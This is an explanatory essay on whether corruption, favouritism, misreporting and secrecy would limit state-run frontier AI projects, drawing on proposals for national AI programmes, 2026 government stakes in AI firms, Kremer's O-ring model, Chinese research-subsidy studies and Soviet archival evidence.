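# Whether corruption and secrecy limit state-run AI projects, and what that means for their risk

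## What is being claimed, and what a state-run AI project is

A state-run AI project is an effort to build frontier AI that a government owns, directs or controls closely enough to set its goals, staffing and secrecy rules. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. At the end of 2026, private companies build these models in both China and the United States. Many people expect governments to take over or direct the work, because the systems that write software for businesses can also find ways into an enemy's networks and help plan military operations. Some people argue that a government's AI would be weaker than a company's, and so less of a threat, because officials steal, flatter their superiors and keep information secret, and complicated technical work goes badly under those conditions.

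In full, the argument has six steps:

1. Building a frontier model is a complex technical project.
2. Complex technical projects need accurate reports about what works, and people who share what they know.
3. Corruption and secrecy destroy both.
4. State projects have more corruption and more secrecy than private ones.
5. So state-run AI projects will produce less capable AI.
6. So state-run AI projects will be less dangerous.

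Corruption here means using office for private gain, including through theft, bribery, favouritism in appointments and falsified results. Secrecy means rules about who may know what. A common form is compartmentalisation, which divides a project so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Corruption and secrecy can each occur without the other, so step 3 makes two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Both can lead to misreporting, in which people tell their superiors that the work is better, safer or further along than it is.

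Step 4 compares governments with AI companies, though people often state it as a fact about governments alone. Companies keep secrets too, and their managers have investors to impress. Governments also differ widely from one another. And a state's AI may be weak for reasons unrelated to corruption or secrecy. The country may be poor, export controls may keep out the best chips, or the planners may have chosen a bad design. Until someone has ruled out these explanations, a weak model from a government laboratory is no evidence for step 3.

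Steps 5 and 6 are separate claims and need separate evidence. Step 5 is about what a project can build, for which the record of earlier state programmes is relevant, while step 6 is about harm. A project well short of the frontier could still produce a model that can break into a power grid and whose safety tests were faked. It could also frighten a rival government into a reckless race without producing much.

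Danger also takes several forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates four: loss of control over the AI itself, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the locking-in of an authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They rate a racing US national project as high-risk for every danger except misuse, which they rate low. They rate today's mostly private arrangement as high-risk for both loss of control and misuse. These ratings are judgments and are not based on measurements. They also list limited proliferation among the national project's advantages, so secrecy, which counts only as a defect in step 3, may reduce one of the four dangers in step 6.

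### What a frontier model takes to build

Developers need compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, puts spending on AI infrastructure by the major US technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025. Developers also need data, including text, code, images, and large sets of tasks whose answers a computer can check. They need algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the recipe for training it. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also need skilled people, who are scarce partly because much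 of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot get from documents. Finally, somebody has to test the model honestly, because nobody can simply read its abilities off its weights.

Honest testing matters long before the model is finished. Researchers try ideas in small runs, then spend the large budget on whatever worked. If a team exaggerates a small result, it carries the mistake into a large run that can occupy a data centre for months. This is the clearest way step 2 applies to AI. A developer can avoid part of the work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but that requires access to somebody else's model.

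A rich government can buy chips more easily than it can keep staff. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, says the leading Chinese companies depend on elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers, quick product cycles and enough autonomy to experiment. It argues that a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers and answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute. This supports step 5 by a different route from step 3, since the loss of engineers could set a laboratory back without any theft or secrecy.

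### How far in a government can go

In the lightest form of state involvement, a government is a customer or a funder. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026. China has invested in AI companies through state-backed venture capital for more than a decade, often with some decision-making rights. In a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of Chinese AI firms that had taken both government and private venture capital received the government money first.

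The size of a government's ownership stake is a poor guide to its control. The US Department of Commerce invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the government ended up with 9.9% of the company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to board papers revealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The government's leverage came from grants it had promised to Intel well before it owned any shares. A golden share separates control from the size of the stake even further, because this special share can carry a veto over major decisions. The US government required one before it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel.

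Governments can also gain control without buying anything. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move in stages. Companies would first have to report on their models and submit to tests, and then get permission for certain training runs and releases. Classified work, secure facilities and government priority over computing capacity would follow. Outright seizure would come only in a crisis or if everything else failed. Some of this has begun. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel that gives the government access to new frontier models 30 days before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards.

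With more state control, a government picks a favoured firm, or merges several, and treats the company as a military contractor. Private shareholders may still own it, but officials decide what it builds, who gets a clearance and who may hear about the work. The most state-controlled form is a closed government laboratory staffed by state employees, like Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs.

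A merged contractor under military direction is state-run, whoever holds the shares, but a subsidy or a 9.9% government stake does not make a project state-run. In early 2026, the Pentagon reportedly objected to Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, though the company was willing to support lawful national-security work. A company that can argue with the government over how its models are used still sets some of its own goals, whereas a state-run project could not have that argument.

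The same test applies to China, where formal ownership is even less informative. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can already shape what a company does through licensing, party channels, allocation of compute and partnerships with state-owned enterprises, so they have less need to seize it. On this account, China is closer than the United States to controlling its AI companies in practice, but it is further from formally nationalising them than many American analysts assume.

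### The proposals for a national project

The best-known statement of the strong form is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all kinds of intellectual work. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, and said the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

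Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts this, but he also argues for it. He thinks no private company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese espionage campaign, and he considers that reason almost decisive on its own. He also objects to a chief executive having sole command of what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he imagines a crisis in which safety tests look ambiguous, there are intelligence reports that China has stolen the model, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He would rather have a government chain of command make that decision than a start-up.

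Aschenbrenner's case for a state project, the leading one, treats secrecy as the main thing the state has to offer. He writes that he is "under no illusions about the government" and is not confident that it would handle such a crisis competently. His historical example is the early American uranium committee, which made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for about $6,000 and later spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The example shows slowness and short-sightedness, so it is weak support for an argument about corruption.

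The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal in the same year. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case at length. It describes the American companies as "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence, and discusses who should own a national project, how to fund it and how to keep spies out.

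The most common reply is that most technologies with military uses never led to anything like the Manhattan Project. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity, and so do the factories that make them, but no government moved its electrical engineers into a secret project. The same was true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet, for which the state was one customer among many. This is because the secrets worth keeping are usually in the last few steps of production. An enemy who understands jet engines in general still cannot build a particular bomber without its blueprints and the people who know how to use them. If AI is a similar general input, armed forces can combine it with their own data and tools, guard those, and leave the rest of the industry alone.

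Defenders of the nuclear comparison answer that a bomb programme had one very hard step, enriching the uranium, and that AI has one too, the training run on an enormous cluster of chips. AI differs from electricity because someone who steals a model's weights has a working model, while someone who steals the plans for a power station still has to build it. This argument justifies strict security around the weights and perhaps around the training methods, with government help if the companies cannot manage alone, but it does not by itself justify putting officials in charge of the research.

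The essay *Soft Nationalization* also rejects the Manhattan Project comparison, and makes the practical objection that no government has nationalised anything like the AI industry, which has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that government control will grow gradually through many separate policies.

Changes in AI spending have also changed what the proposal means. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argued that a state could speed up AGI by spending heavily on it only once the basic science had broken the problem into parts that many teams could work on at once. They pointed out that the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They reckoned that a true Manhattan Project for AI would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing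 efforts, more than private funders could provide. The original project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, a share worth some $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas were writing. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as a sign that nobody had a workable plan.

American technology companies now spend more than five times that $80 billion in a year, and ten times their spending would be over $4 trillion. A government that started a national project today would therefore be unlikely to increase funding decisively. It would mostly take charge of what companies had already built and add its own direction, appointments and secrecy rules. The quality of those rules would matter more to the outcome than it did in 1942, when the state was also the only possible source of the money.

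### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had announced the takeover of a leading AI company or the creation of a central laboratory to replace the private ones. So nobody can yet test step 5 by comparing a closed state laboratory at the frontier with a private competitor.

In the United States, discussion has been about the government taking shares in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that President Trump spoke warmly in June of making the public a partner in AI companies. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies should give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic had not discussed a stake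 with the White House at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On 2 December Primack wrote that Trump had mused in public about a stake in Nvidia, the chip designer, and that senior officials wanted people to take the remarks seriously.

A 5% holding would leave the companies in charge of their own research. A Senate bill, S. 4825, would go much further by requiring certain AI companies to hand half their equity to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. Outside government, some writers want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories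 under democratic control if they fail financially. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues against any government control or ownership and regards the demand for it as one that recurs with every major technology.

The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. In the November 2025 executive order that launched it, Trump called the race for AI dominance "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order set no defined budget, according to Scientific American. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) later announced funding and the involvement of more than 15 federal agencies. Five billion dollars is less than 1% of the projected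 2026 U.S. AI investment reported by the Congressional Research Service. China has inaugurated a state-owned National Data Group, according to a November 2026 bulletin from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. This extends state ownership over data, one of the inputs to AI, but the companies that train the leading Chinese models remain private.

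## How corruption damages a technical project

Corruption can damage a technical project in four ways. People steal its money, officials give its contracts to the wrong suppliers, managers choose staff for loyalty or connections, and people at any level report results they did not get. A state-run AI project could suffer from one of these without the others, and some do much more harm than others. Theft is the most obvious but often the least harmful, because it takes a share of the budget and may leave the rest of the work unaffected. The other three lower the quality of the work, and small drops in quality can make a complicated project fail.

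### How small faults multiply

The standard way to show this comes from economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied products that need many tasks done right. His title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. His formula for expected output is:

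E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital. The number of tasks is n, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the quality of one task, measured as the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5%.

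Small differences in how reliably people do each step matter a lot because the success rates multiply. If a project has 50 steps, a failure at any step ruins the result, and people do each step right 99% of the time, the project succeeds about 61% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds only about 8% of the time. Someone who inspected a single step might not notice the difference between 99% and 95%.

Bad work in one department also makes good work elsewhere less valuable. In Kremer's example, quality halves in two of an economy's tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from doing any other task better. Workers then have less reason to improve their skills. In Kremer's model, the best workers also end up working with each other, because their skill earns the most there. A laboratory that staffs two departments through nepotism may therefore lose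 good engineers from its other departments too.

The model doesn't hold where people can find and repair faults. Kremer discusses production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item before anyone wastes more effort on it, and critical jobs with a backup, such as a second pilot. Suppose that, in the project whose steps each succeed 95% of the time, inspectors find nine out of ten faults and engineers repair all of those. Each step then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the whole project succeeds about 78% of the time instead of 8%. If the inspectors take bribes and report only one fault in ten, the project's chance of success falls to about 10%. Real engineering projects depend heavily on this kind of checking, so corruption among the people who do it causes more damage than the same amount of corruption almost anywhere else.

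Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. If one cause instead spoiled all 50 steps in 5% of projects, the other 95% would still succeed. He further assumes that several mediocre workers cannot replace a good one, but in many jobs they can. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins, 2013) describes a version of the model by the economist Garett Jones that adds a "foolproof" sector alongside Kremer's fragile one. Most large projects contain both kinds of work.

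### Stolen money

In Kremer's formula, theft reduces k, the capital. If α is one third, a common value in economics, a thief who takes 10% of the capital lowers output by about 3.5%. A 10% drop in the quality of a single task lowers output by 10%, and the same drop in all 50 tasks leaves almost nothing. A rich government can also make up for a 10% theft by raising the budget about 11%, which is expensive but doesn't require solving a technical problem.

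In the Soviet cases that Harrison (2010) studied in *Forging Success*, managers who lied about meeting their production plans gained less on average than the value of the output they falsely claimed. The cases come from the files of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. The public loss, meaning the value of the falsely claimed output, averaged nearly 1.7 million rubles in the 46 cases where he could calculate it. The private gain, mostly unearned bonuses, averaged about 170,000 rubles, but he could calculate it for only 11 cases. The gap was much smaller among cases that went to court, at roughly 124,000 rubles lost and 80,000 gained. These sets of cases are small and different, so the ten-to-one ratio of loss to gain is only a rough guide.

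Theft does more harm when the thief has to hide it. An official who steals from the concrete budget may accept weak concrete, then pay an inspector to approve it. A thief can also use the money to gain power over the project. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a vice chief engineer at China's railway ministry who took 47 million yuan in bribes, about $7.5 million. He used nearly half of it to try to buy membership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's highest scientific honour. He missed election by one vote in 2009, though he had never published a peer-reviewed article.

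### Contracts for the wrong supplier

When a supplier can win a contract through gifts, it has less reason to do good work. The project then gets a worse component, and engineers elsewhere have to work around it or fail because of it. The damage can also pass through several firms, since suppliers have suppliers of their own. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the weakest-link idea to chains of production, where a problem at any point can reduce output.

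The best evidence on this comes from Chinese research subsidies. These are grants rather than contracts, but officials face the same choice between a capable firm and one that gives them gifts. Subsidies pay for about a fifth of Chinese firms' research and development, and local and provincial officials hand out most of them without the independent scientific panels that are typical in the West. *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and colleagues, 2019) measured a firm's merit by the number of patents it produced for its research spending, and corruption by its spending on entertainment and travel, a category that Chinese firms often use for banquets and gifts. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure received about 10% more in subsidies, relative to its revenue.

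To test whether corruption was making the subsidies less useful, Fang and colleagues compared firms before and after two kinds of event that should have weakened corrupt ties. One was the removal of top provincial officials on corruption charges, which happened in different provinces in different years from 2012 onwards. The other was the departure of the head of a provincial technology bureau, after which a firm's past gifts to that person were of little use. After both kinds of event, subsidies depended more on merit and less on entertainment spending, and the link between subsidies and later patents became at least twice as strong.

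The published version of the study, *Anticorruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, reports the same pattern. The study covered 42 removed officials and 52 unexpected changes at technology bureaus, according to *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. The summary also reports that, after corruption fell, a one-standard-deviation increase in subsidies was associated with a 56% increase in a firm's later rate of US patenting.

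These findings call for caution because entertainment spending includes legitimate business trips and patents are a crude measure of good research. Fang and colleagues also say they have not shown that subsidies cause innovation, only that the two were more closely correlated after corruption fell. Fear of punishment may stop officials taking gifts, but it does not teach them to recognise a good research proposal. In provinces where no official lost his job, SCCEI reports, corruption came to have less influence on subsidies, but merit had no more influence than before.

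### People chosen for connections or loyalty

An unqualified person in a senior post can do more lasting damage than a bad supplier, because they choose staff, suppliers and research directions. This is hard to study because an outsider usually cannot tell whether someone got a job from a friend as a favour or because the friend knew they were good.

Fisman and colleagues studied elections to China's academies of sciences and engineering to separate favouritism from knowledge of a nominee's ability. The academies elect new fellows every two years, and a standing committee in each department has a lot of influence over the vote. People from the same hometown often exchange favours in China, but a shared birthplace gives a committee member little information about a nominee's ability. They therefore compared nominees who had a hometown tie to a committee member in their own department with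 nominees who had none. Between 2001 and 2013, the tie raised a nominee's chance of election by about 39%, from 13.7% to roughly 19%, almost as much as having written a paper with at least 100 citations.

Hometown ties helped candidates only in the final round, when fellows meet in person, and not in the first, when fellows assess applications in writing. Ties to committee members in other departments did not help. Having attended the same university, which should give fellows more inside knowledge of a candidate's ability, had no consistent effect. Among those elected, people with hometown ties were about half as likely as the others to have a paper with 100 citations. This pattern looks much more like favouritism than like good information about candidates.

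In 2007 the academies raised the required share of yes votes from half to two thirds, and newspapers began publishing the lists of candidates. The hometown advantage then almost disappeared. Fisman and colleagues suspect the higher threshold was an important cause, though they cannot separate its effect from that of the publicity.

The effect on the academies as a whole was also small. Only about 14% of the new fellows had a hometown tie, and Fisman and colleagues calculate that banning such ties from the process would have raised the share of fellows with a highly cited paper by 2.7 percentage points. They studied only one kind of favouritism, so the total effect could be larger. Elections also had consequences outside the academies. Being elected more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president, and each fellow was associated with about $9.5 million a year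 in extra government funding for their university. Nobody measured how much worse the resulting science was.

Favouritism is common in democracies too. Fisman and colleagues cite research showing that US health-research grants go more often to applicants with links to a reviewer, that professional ties predict academic promotion in Spain, and that family ties play a role in Italian academic hiring. Connections also don't always help in China. *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2020) found that hometown and college connections were each associated with a 5 to 9 percentage point lower chance of selection for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, possibly because members of the same faction compete with each other.

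Choosing people for loyalty is a different problem, since a government may do it to protect itself without anyone gaining privately. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) discusses the prediction that dictators will test the loyalty of able subordinates more strictly than that of mediocre ones, because an able traitor is more dangerous. In the Soviet Union, the KGB, the security police, decided who could hold most positions of responsibility. Its files suggest that it was not even good at judging loyalty. In one Lithuanian city in 1972, it held 128 pieces of compromising evidence on 79 people in senior positions, and only three concerned anything those people were doing at the time. The rest was mainly about their relatives, their childhoods or what they had done decades earlier.

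Harrison thinks the damage from vetting to the Soviet economy may have been limited, because its leaders had designed it for mass production by ordinary people with basic training. Officials also kept many suspect people in their posts because they had too few reliable replacements. Frontier research depends more on unusual talent, so the same kind of vetting could do more harm to a frontier project.

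### False reports

Misreporting is probably the most damaging of the four, because managers cannot fix a fault they do not know about. It can also spread where nobody is stealing, since an engineer who fears punishment for a delay has reason to hide it.

Soviet managers had strong reasons to falsify their results. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percent lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary, and repeated failure could wreck his career. Harrison's files contain 88 cases of falsification from 1943 to 1962 that investigators confirmed. Where he could measure it, the false part of the report averaged 22% of the plan. The deception lasted seven to eight months on average, and the average case involved more than five people. Buyers often had to take part, because they would notice if parts never arrived. Local party officials frequently helped because their own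 reputations depended on local results.

In August 1943, a tank factory in the Urals told Moscow that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not finish the August tanks until the middle of September. At the end of September, it was still 44% short of that month's plan. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly. In early October, the factory reported that it had slightly exceeded the plan, and a minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. It finished the September tanks on 15 October. Harrison thinks the prize probably exposed the fraud, because workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

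In this case Moscow got its tanks, about two weeks late. Other lies concealed work nobody intended to finish. In 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done the same in earlier years, and repairing the housing it added in 1958 and 1959 cost 27 million rubles.

The authorities punished very few of the people responsible. By Harrison's 2017 count, four of the 88 cases led to expulsion from the party, two to dismissal and two to prosecution. His 2010 paper describes the same files a little differently, saying that the party or ministry withdrew its protection in about one case in five and that officials considered prosecution in one in seven. In both accounts, most managers received only a reprimand or a move to another post. The penalties also had no measurable relation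 to the size of the fraud. Party leaders needed experienced managers and often could not tell whether someone had lied for personal gain or to keep production going.

Brief crackdowns were much harsher. Between October 1946 and January 1947, the courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted for this offence and sentenced four to death. The trials faded out within months. Harrison points to research showing that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity, and Soviet managers faced only a small chance of a severe penalty.

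These are only the cases that someone reported, Moscow chose to investigate and clerks filed correctly, so the typical exaggeration was probably much smaller than 22%. Harrison believes that small exaggerations were everywhere and that large frauds were rarer. The cases come from factories, farms and building sites, and none from research laboratories. Lying also sometimes did less harm than obeying. Around 1960, regional leaders promised Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, impossible increases in meat production, and met part of the target by counting the same meat several times. Harrison argues that consumers would have suffered more in the long run if the regions had met the targets honestly by slaughtering even more of their herds.

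People in private companies face the same temptation. In a 2009 survey of more than 2,600 firms that Harrison cites, 6.6% of those that paid their senior executives no performance bonus had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of those where performance pay made up more than half of executive pay. Among scientists, about 2% admitted to fabricating data across 18 studies, and 34% admitted to lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient data points. People therefore lie about results when a good report brings a large reward and nobody independent checks it, whether they work for a government or a company.

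### Can corruption coexist with fast growth?

China is the obvious objection to all this. It had widespread corruption for decades and grew faster than almost any other country. In *China's Gilded Age* (2020), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang explains this by dividing corruption into four types:

| | Theft | Exchange of favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary officials** | Petty theft: small-scale stealing and extortion | Speed money: small bribes to get past delays |
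| **Powerful officials** | Grand theft: embezzlement of large public sums | Access money: large rewards for valuable privileges, such as cheap land or contracts |

Ang argues that the two kinds of theft drain an economy, while access money can go along with rapid investment. A developer who pays a mayor for land wants to build on it, and the mayor wants the developer to succeed because a growing city brings promotions and more bribes. She says China reduced theft and petty extortion while access money grew. She compares access money to steroids because it produces fast growth with serious side effects, including wasteful building, inequality and financial risk.

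Her argument is a good reason not to treat a country's general level of corruption as a measure of what its engineers can do. It applies less well inside a frontier project. A mayor can see whether a developer has built a tower, and buyers will notice if the flats are bad, but a minister cannot easily tell whether a research result is real. If there is only one national laboratory, no competitor will expose a false result. Access money also rewards whoever can pay, which matters more when only a few teams can do the work than when many firms can build flats.

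Fang and colleagues' results are evidence against the optimistic view that corruption helps research by getting around slow bureaucracy, which some economists hold, at least for small favours such as banquets and gifts. Firms that spent more on these received larger subsidies, and subsidies were more closely associated with later patents when gifts mattered less. But even before the crackdown, officials gave some weight to merit, partly because their own promotions depended on local economic growth, which is close to the mechanism Ang describes.

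How much corruption damages a project depends on where in the project it occurs. A company that bribes a governor for cheap land and electricity can still hire the best engineers, test their work honestly and build something excellent. But a laboratory could fail even without any theft if its director got the job through a patron and its testers report to that director.

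## What secrecy costs a project, and what it buys

Secrecy can slow a project down even if everyone in it is honest. An engineer may spend months on a problem that another team has already solved, or miss a fault that someone not cleared to see the work would have spotted. But secrecy also keeps rivals from copying the work, so a project can have too little of it as well as too much. In *Secret Leviathan*, a 2023 book on the Soviet Union, Harrison calls this the secrecy/capacity trade-off. Capacity means a state's ability to make decisions and have people carry them out without long delays, needless paperwork or diverted effort.

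Harrison thinks a little secrecy raises state capacity because it "keeps out opportunists and troublemakers", but that past some point, more secrecy still makes the rulers safer while leaving the state less able to get things done. Åslund (2023), reviewing Harrison's book, objects that Harrison never shows that any secrecy is productive. The Nordic countries have been unusually open since the 18th century and, in Åslund's view, have the least corruption and the greatest state capacity in the world. Their record is good evidence about ordinary government but weaker evidence about weapons research, which Nordic governments also keep secret.

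The Soviet Union was an extreme case of secrecy. Between 1930 and 1941, its central government and main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees and published only 3,990 of them, about one in eight, according to figures Harrison cites. Officials were entitled to know only what their superiors decided they needed. The costs of secrecy are easier to see in a country like this, but they are probably smaller where the rules are milder.

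### Paperwork and fear

Whenever a Soviet official wrote, sent, stored or destroyed a secret document, somebody had to record it. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, compares this to a tax on every piece of government business. The records were also secret, so clerks had to keep track of them in the same way.

He estimated the burden from the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, which has an unusually detailed digital catalogue. Of the 1,003 management files that survive from 1954 to 1982, 34% existed to track other secret files. No other activity he could identify, including police work, took up as large a share. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, roughly 1,000 per employee.

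The 34% share may be too low, because clerks seem to have burned most of the ledgers in which they logged secret letters. It could also be too high for the Soviet government as a whole, because the KGB may have been more secretive than other Soviet organisations. Harrison (2015) adds in *Costing secrecy* that it is "completely speculative" to assume that every kind of work produces the same amount of paper.

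For comparison, he cites the US departments of Defense, State and Justice, which in 2010 spent 3.1% of the direct cost of the relevant activities on protecting secrets. The gap is large, but the Soviet figure counts files in a secret police archive, while the US figure counts spending by much broader departments decades later. Even if a third of Soviet office work went on tracking secrets, a Soviet weapons laboratory would not necessarily have lost a third of its research.

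A sudden change in the law gives better evidence that secrecy slows work down. In June 1947 Stalin introduced long prison terms for officials who disclosed state secrets by accident or through carelessness. The existence and location of each labour camp were state secrets, but the camps also sold fuel and metals and bought food, clothing and equipment. To buy food, a commandant had to tell the supplier where to send it and tell the State Bank who he was, and under the new law he could go to prison for either disclosure.

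Harrison followed the resulting correspondence, in which commandants wrote to their superiors to share responsibility for the problem. Officials in Moscow set up a series of working groups and discussed several solutions over the next few years, but adopted none. The government's 1948 instructions for handling secret documents were top secret, so people cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they faced prison for breaking.

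The camps slowed down but kept working, because officials found ways around the law and gradually stopped worrying about it. The damage would have been far worse if people had obeyed it strictly. This case is fairly persuasive because the rules changed abruptly while the camps' work stayed the same, but Harrison has no figure for the lost output.

### Who gets a clearance, and what leaders know

The KGB had power over Soviet careers because managers needed clearance to read secret papers. Its files from Panevėžys, Lithuania, cover ten people it had refused clearance. Of the 28 pieces of evidence against them in Harrison's data, 18 concerned their relatives and only five concerned their own recent actions.

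Those ten people averaged 14.2 years of education, compared with 13.3 for six who had top-secret clearance despite similar evidence. This fits the theory that vetting keeps out able people, but the groups are far too small to establish it. All ten were still in their jobs. Managers sometimes appointed people before the KGB had finished checking them, then stalled when it told them to remove someone.

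The KGB refused about 7% of applicants in Soviet Lithuania in 1973. American agencies turn people away too. In 2011, according to figures Harrison collected, the US National Security Agency refused 8%, the CIA more than 5%, and several other agencies no more than 1.2%. The refusal rate is a poor measure of the harm because it leaves out people who never apply and doesn't show whether the agency turned away the right ones.

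Secrecy can also leave the people in charge without basic facts. In 1980 the official Soviet defence budget was 17.1 billion rubles, or 2.8% of national income. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent research group, estimated it at 48.7 billion, and the CIA at 94 billion. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to publish the real figure because Western governments would not trust his arms-control offers while he used an obviously false one. He could not, because nobody in the leadership knew what it was.

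When Soviet officials tried to add up military spending, the total was implausibly small because arms factories sold weapons to the military for far less than they cost to make. Hidden subsidies covered the rest, and there were too many for anyone to find quickly. One senior party official suggested inventing an acceptable figure. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles, which was still well below even moderate Western estimates.

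Soviet leaders did not know what their arsenal cost, which was a serious failure of government, but their engineers still built one to match the American arsenal. Harrison notes that none of the officials involved suggested that military spending was bankrupting the country. Not knowing the cost left the leaders unable to decide sensibly whether the weapons were worth the money, and it lost them some credibility abroad.

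### Secrecy as cover for corruption

Auditors cannot find theft in accounts they aren't allowed to read. In the 1930s, officials in Soviet civilian ministries kept money for illegal payments and bonuses in funds labelled "secret", where auditors did not see it. Harrison found similar behaviour in the arms industry, where the victim was the defence ministry.

By law, arms makers had to sell equipment for what it cost to make plus a fixed margin. If a gun costs 100 rubles to make and the margin is 5%, its price should be 105 rubles, but a factory that persuades the buyer that the gun costs 120 will get 126. To catch this, the ministry needed the factory's real costs, which managers refused to provide, saying they were military secrets. Managers also withheld information about how much they could produce in a war, and designers kept their projects secret from potential buyers and competitors.

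The defence ministry complained repeatedly, but the industry kept delaying. Withholding the information did not protect the country from spies, because the ministry asking for it would have to fight with the weapons. Harrison's evidence comes from the 1930s, though press reports suggest this was still happening half a century later.

Ministries could withhold information from each other in the same way. In 1948 the Finance Ministry was budgeting for the upkeep of millions of prisoners and guards, and it asked the Interior Ministry to confirm their numbers. The Interior Ministry refused because too many finance and bank staff would see the figures. Harrison does not report that the Interior Ministry was inflating its budget claim, but the Finance Ministry would have had trouble finding out if it was.

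Even the system for tracking secrets could hide wrongdoing. During a 1949 investigation of Gosplan, the state planning agency, 33 documents that its records listed as destroyed turned up at the home of an official in its secret department. The Communist Party also investigated its own members in secret, including those in the 88 fraud cases described earlier, so the public rarely heard what it found.

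Harrison says corruption doesn't require official secrecy, since anyone with a private office can take a bribe. But official secrecy makes corruption harder to discover, because people can refuse awkward questions while following the rules. A project can limit this problem by giving a few independent auditors full clearance, but then no outsiders check those auditors.

### Dictatorship or the threat of war?

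Harrison thinks Soviet leaders kept so much secret mainly to protect their own hold on power. Dmitry Fomin, a researcher at an economics institute in Novosibirsk, argues instead in *The myth of Leviathan* (2024) that they were mainly protecting the country from attack, as other governments did during the Second World War and the Cold War.

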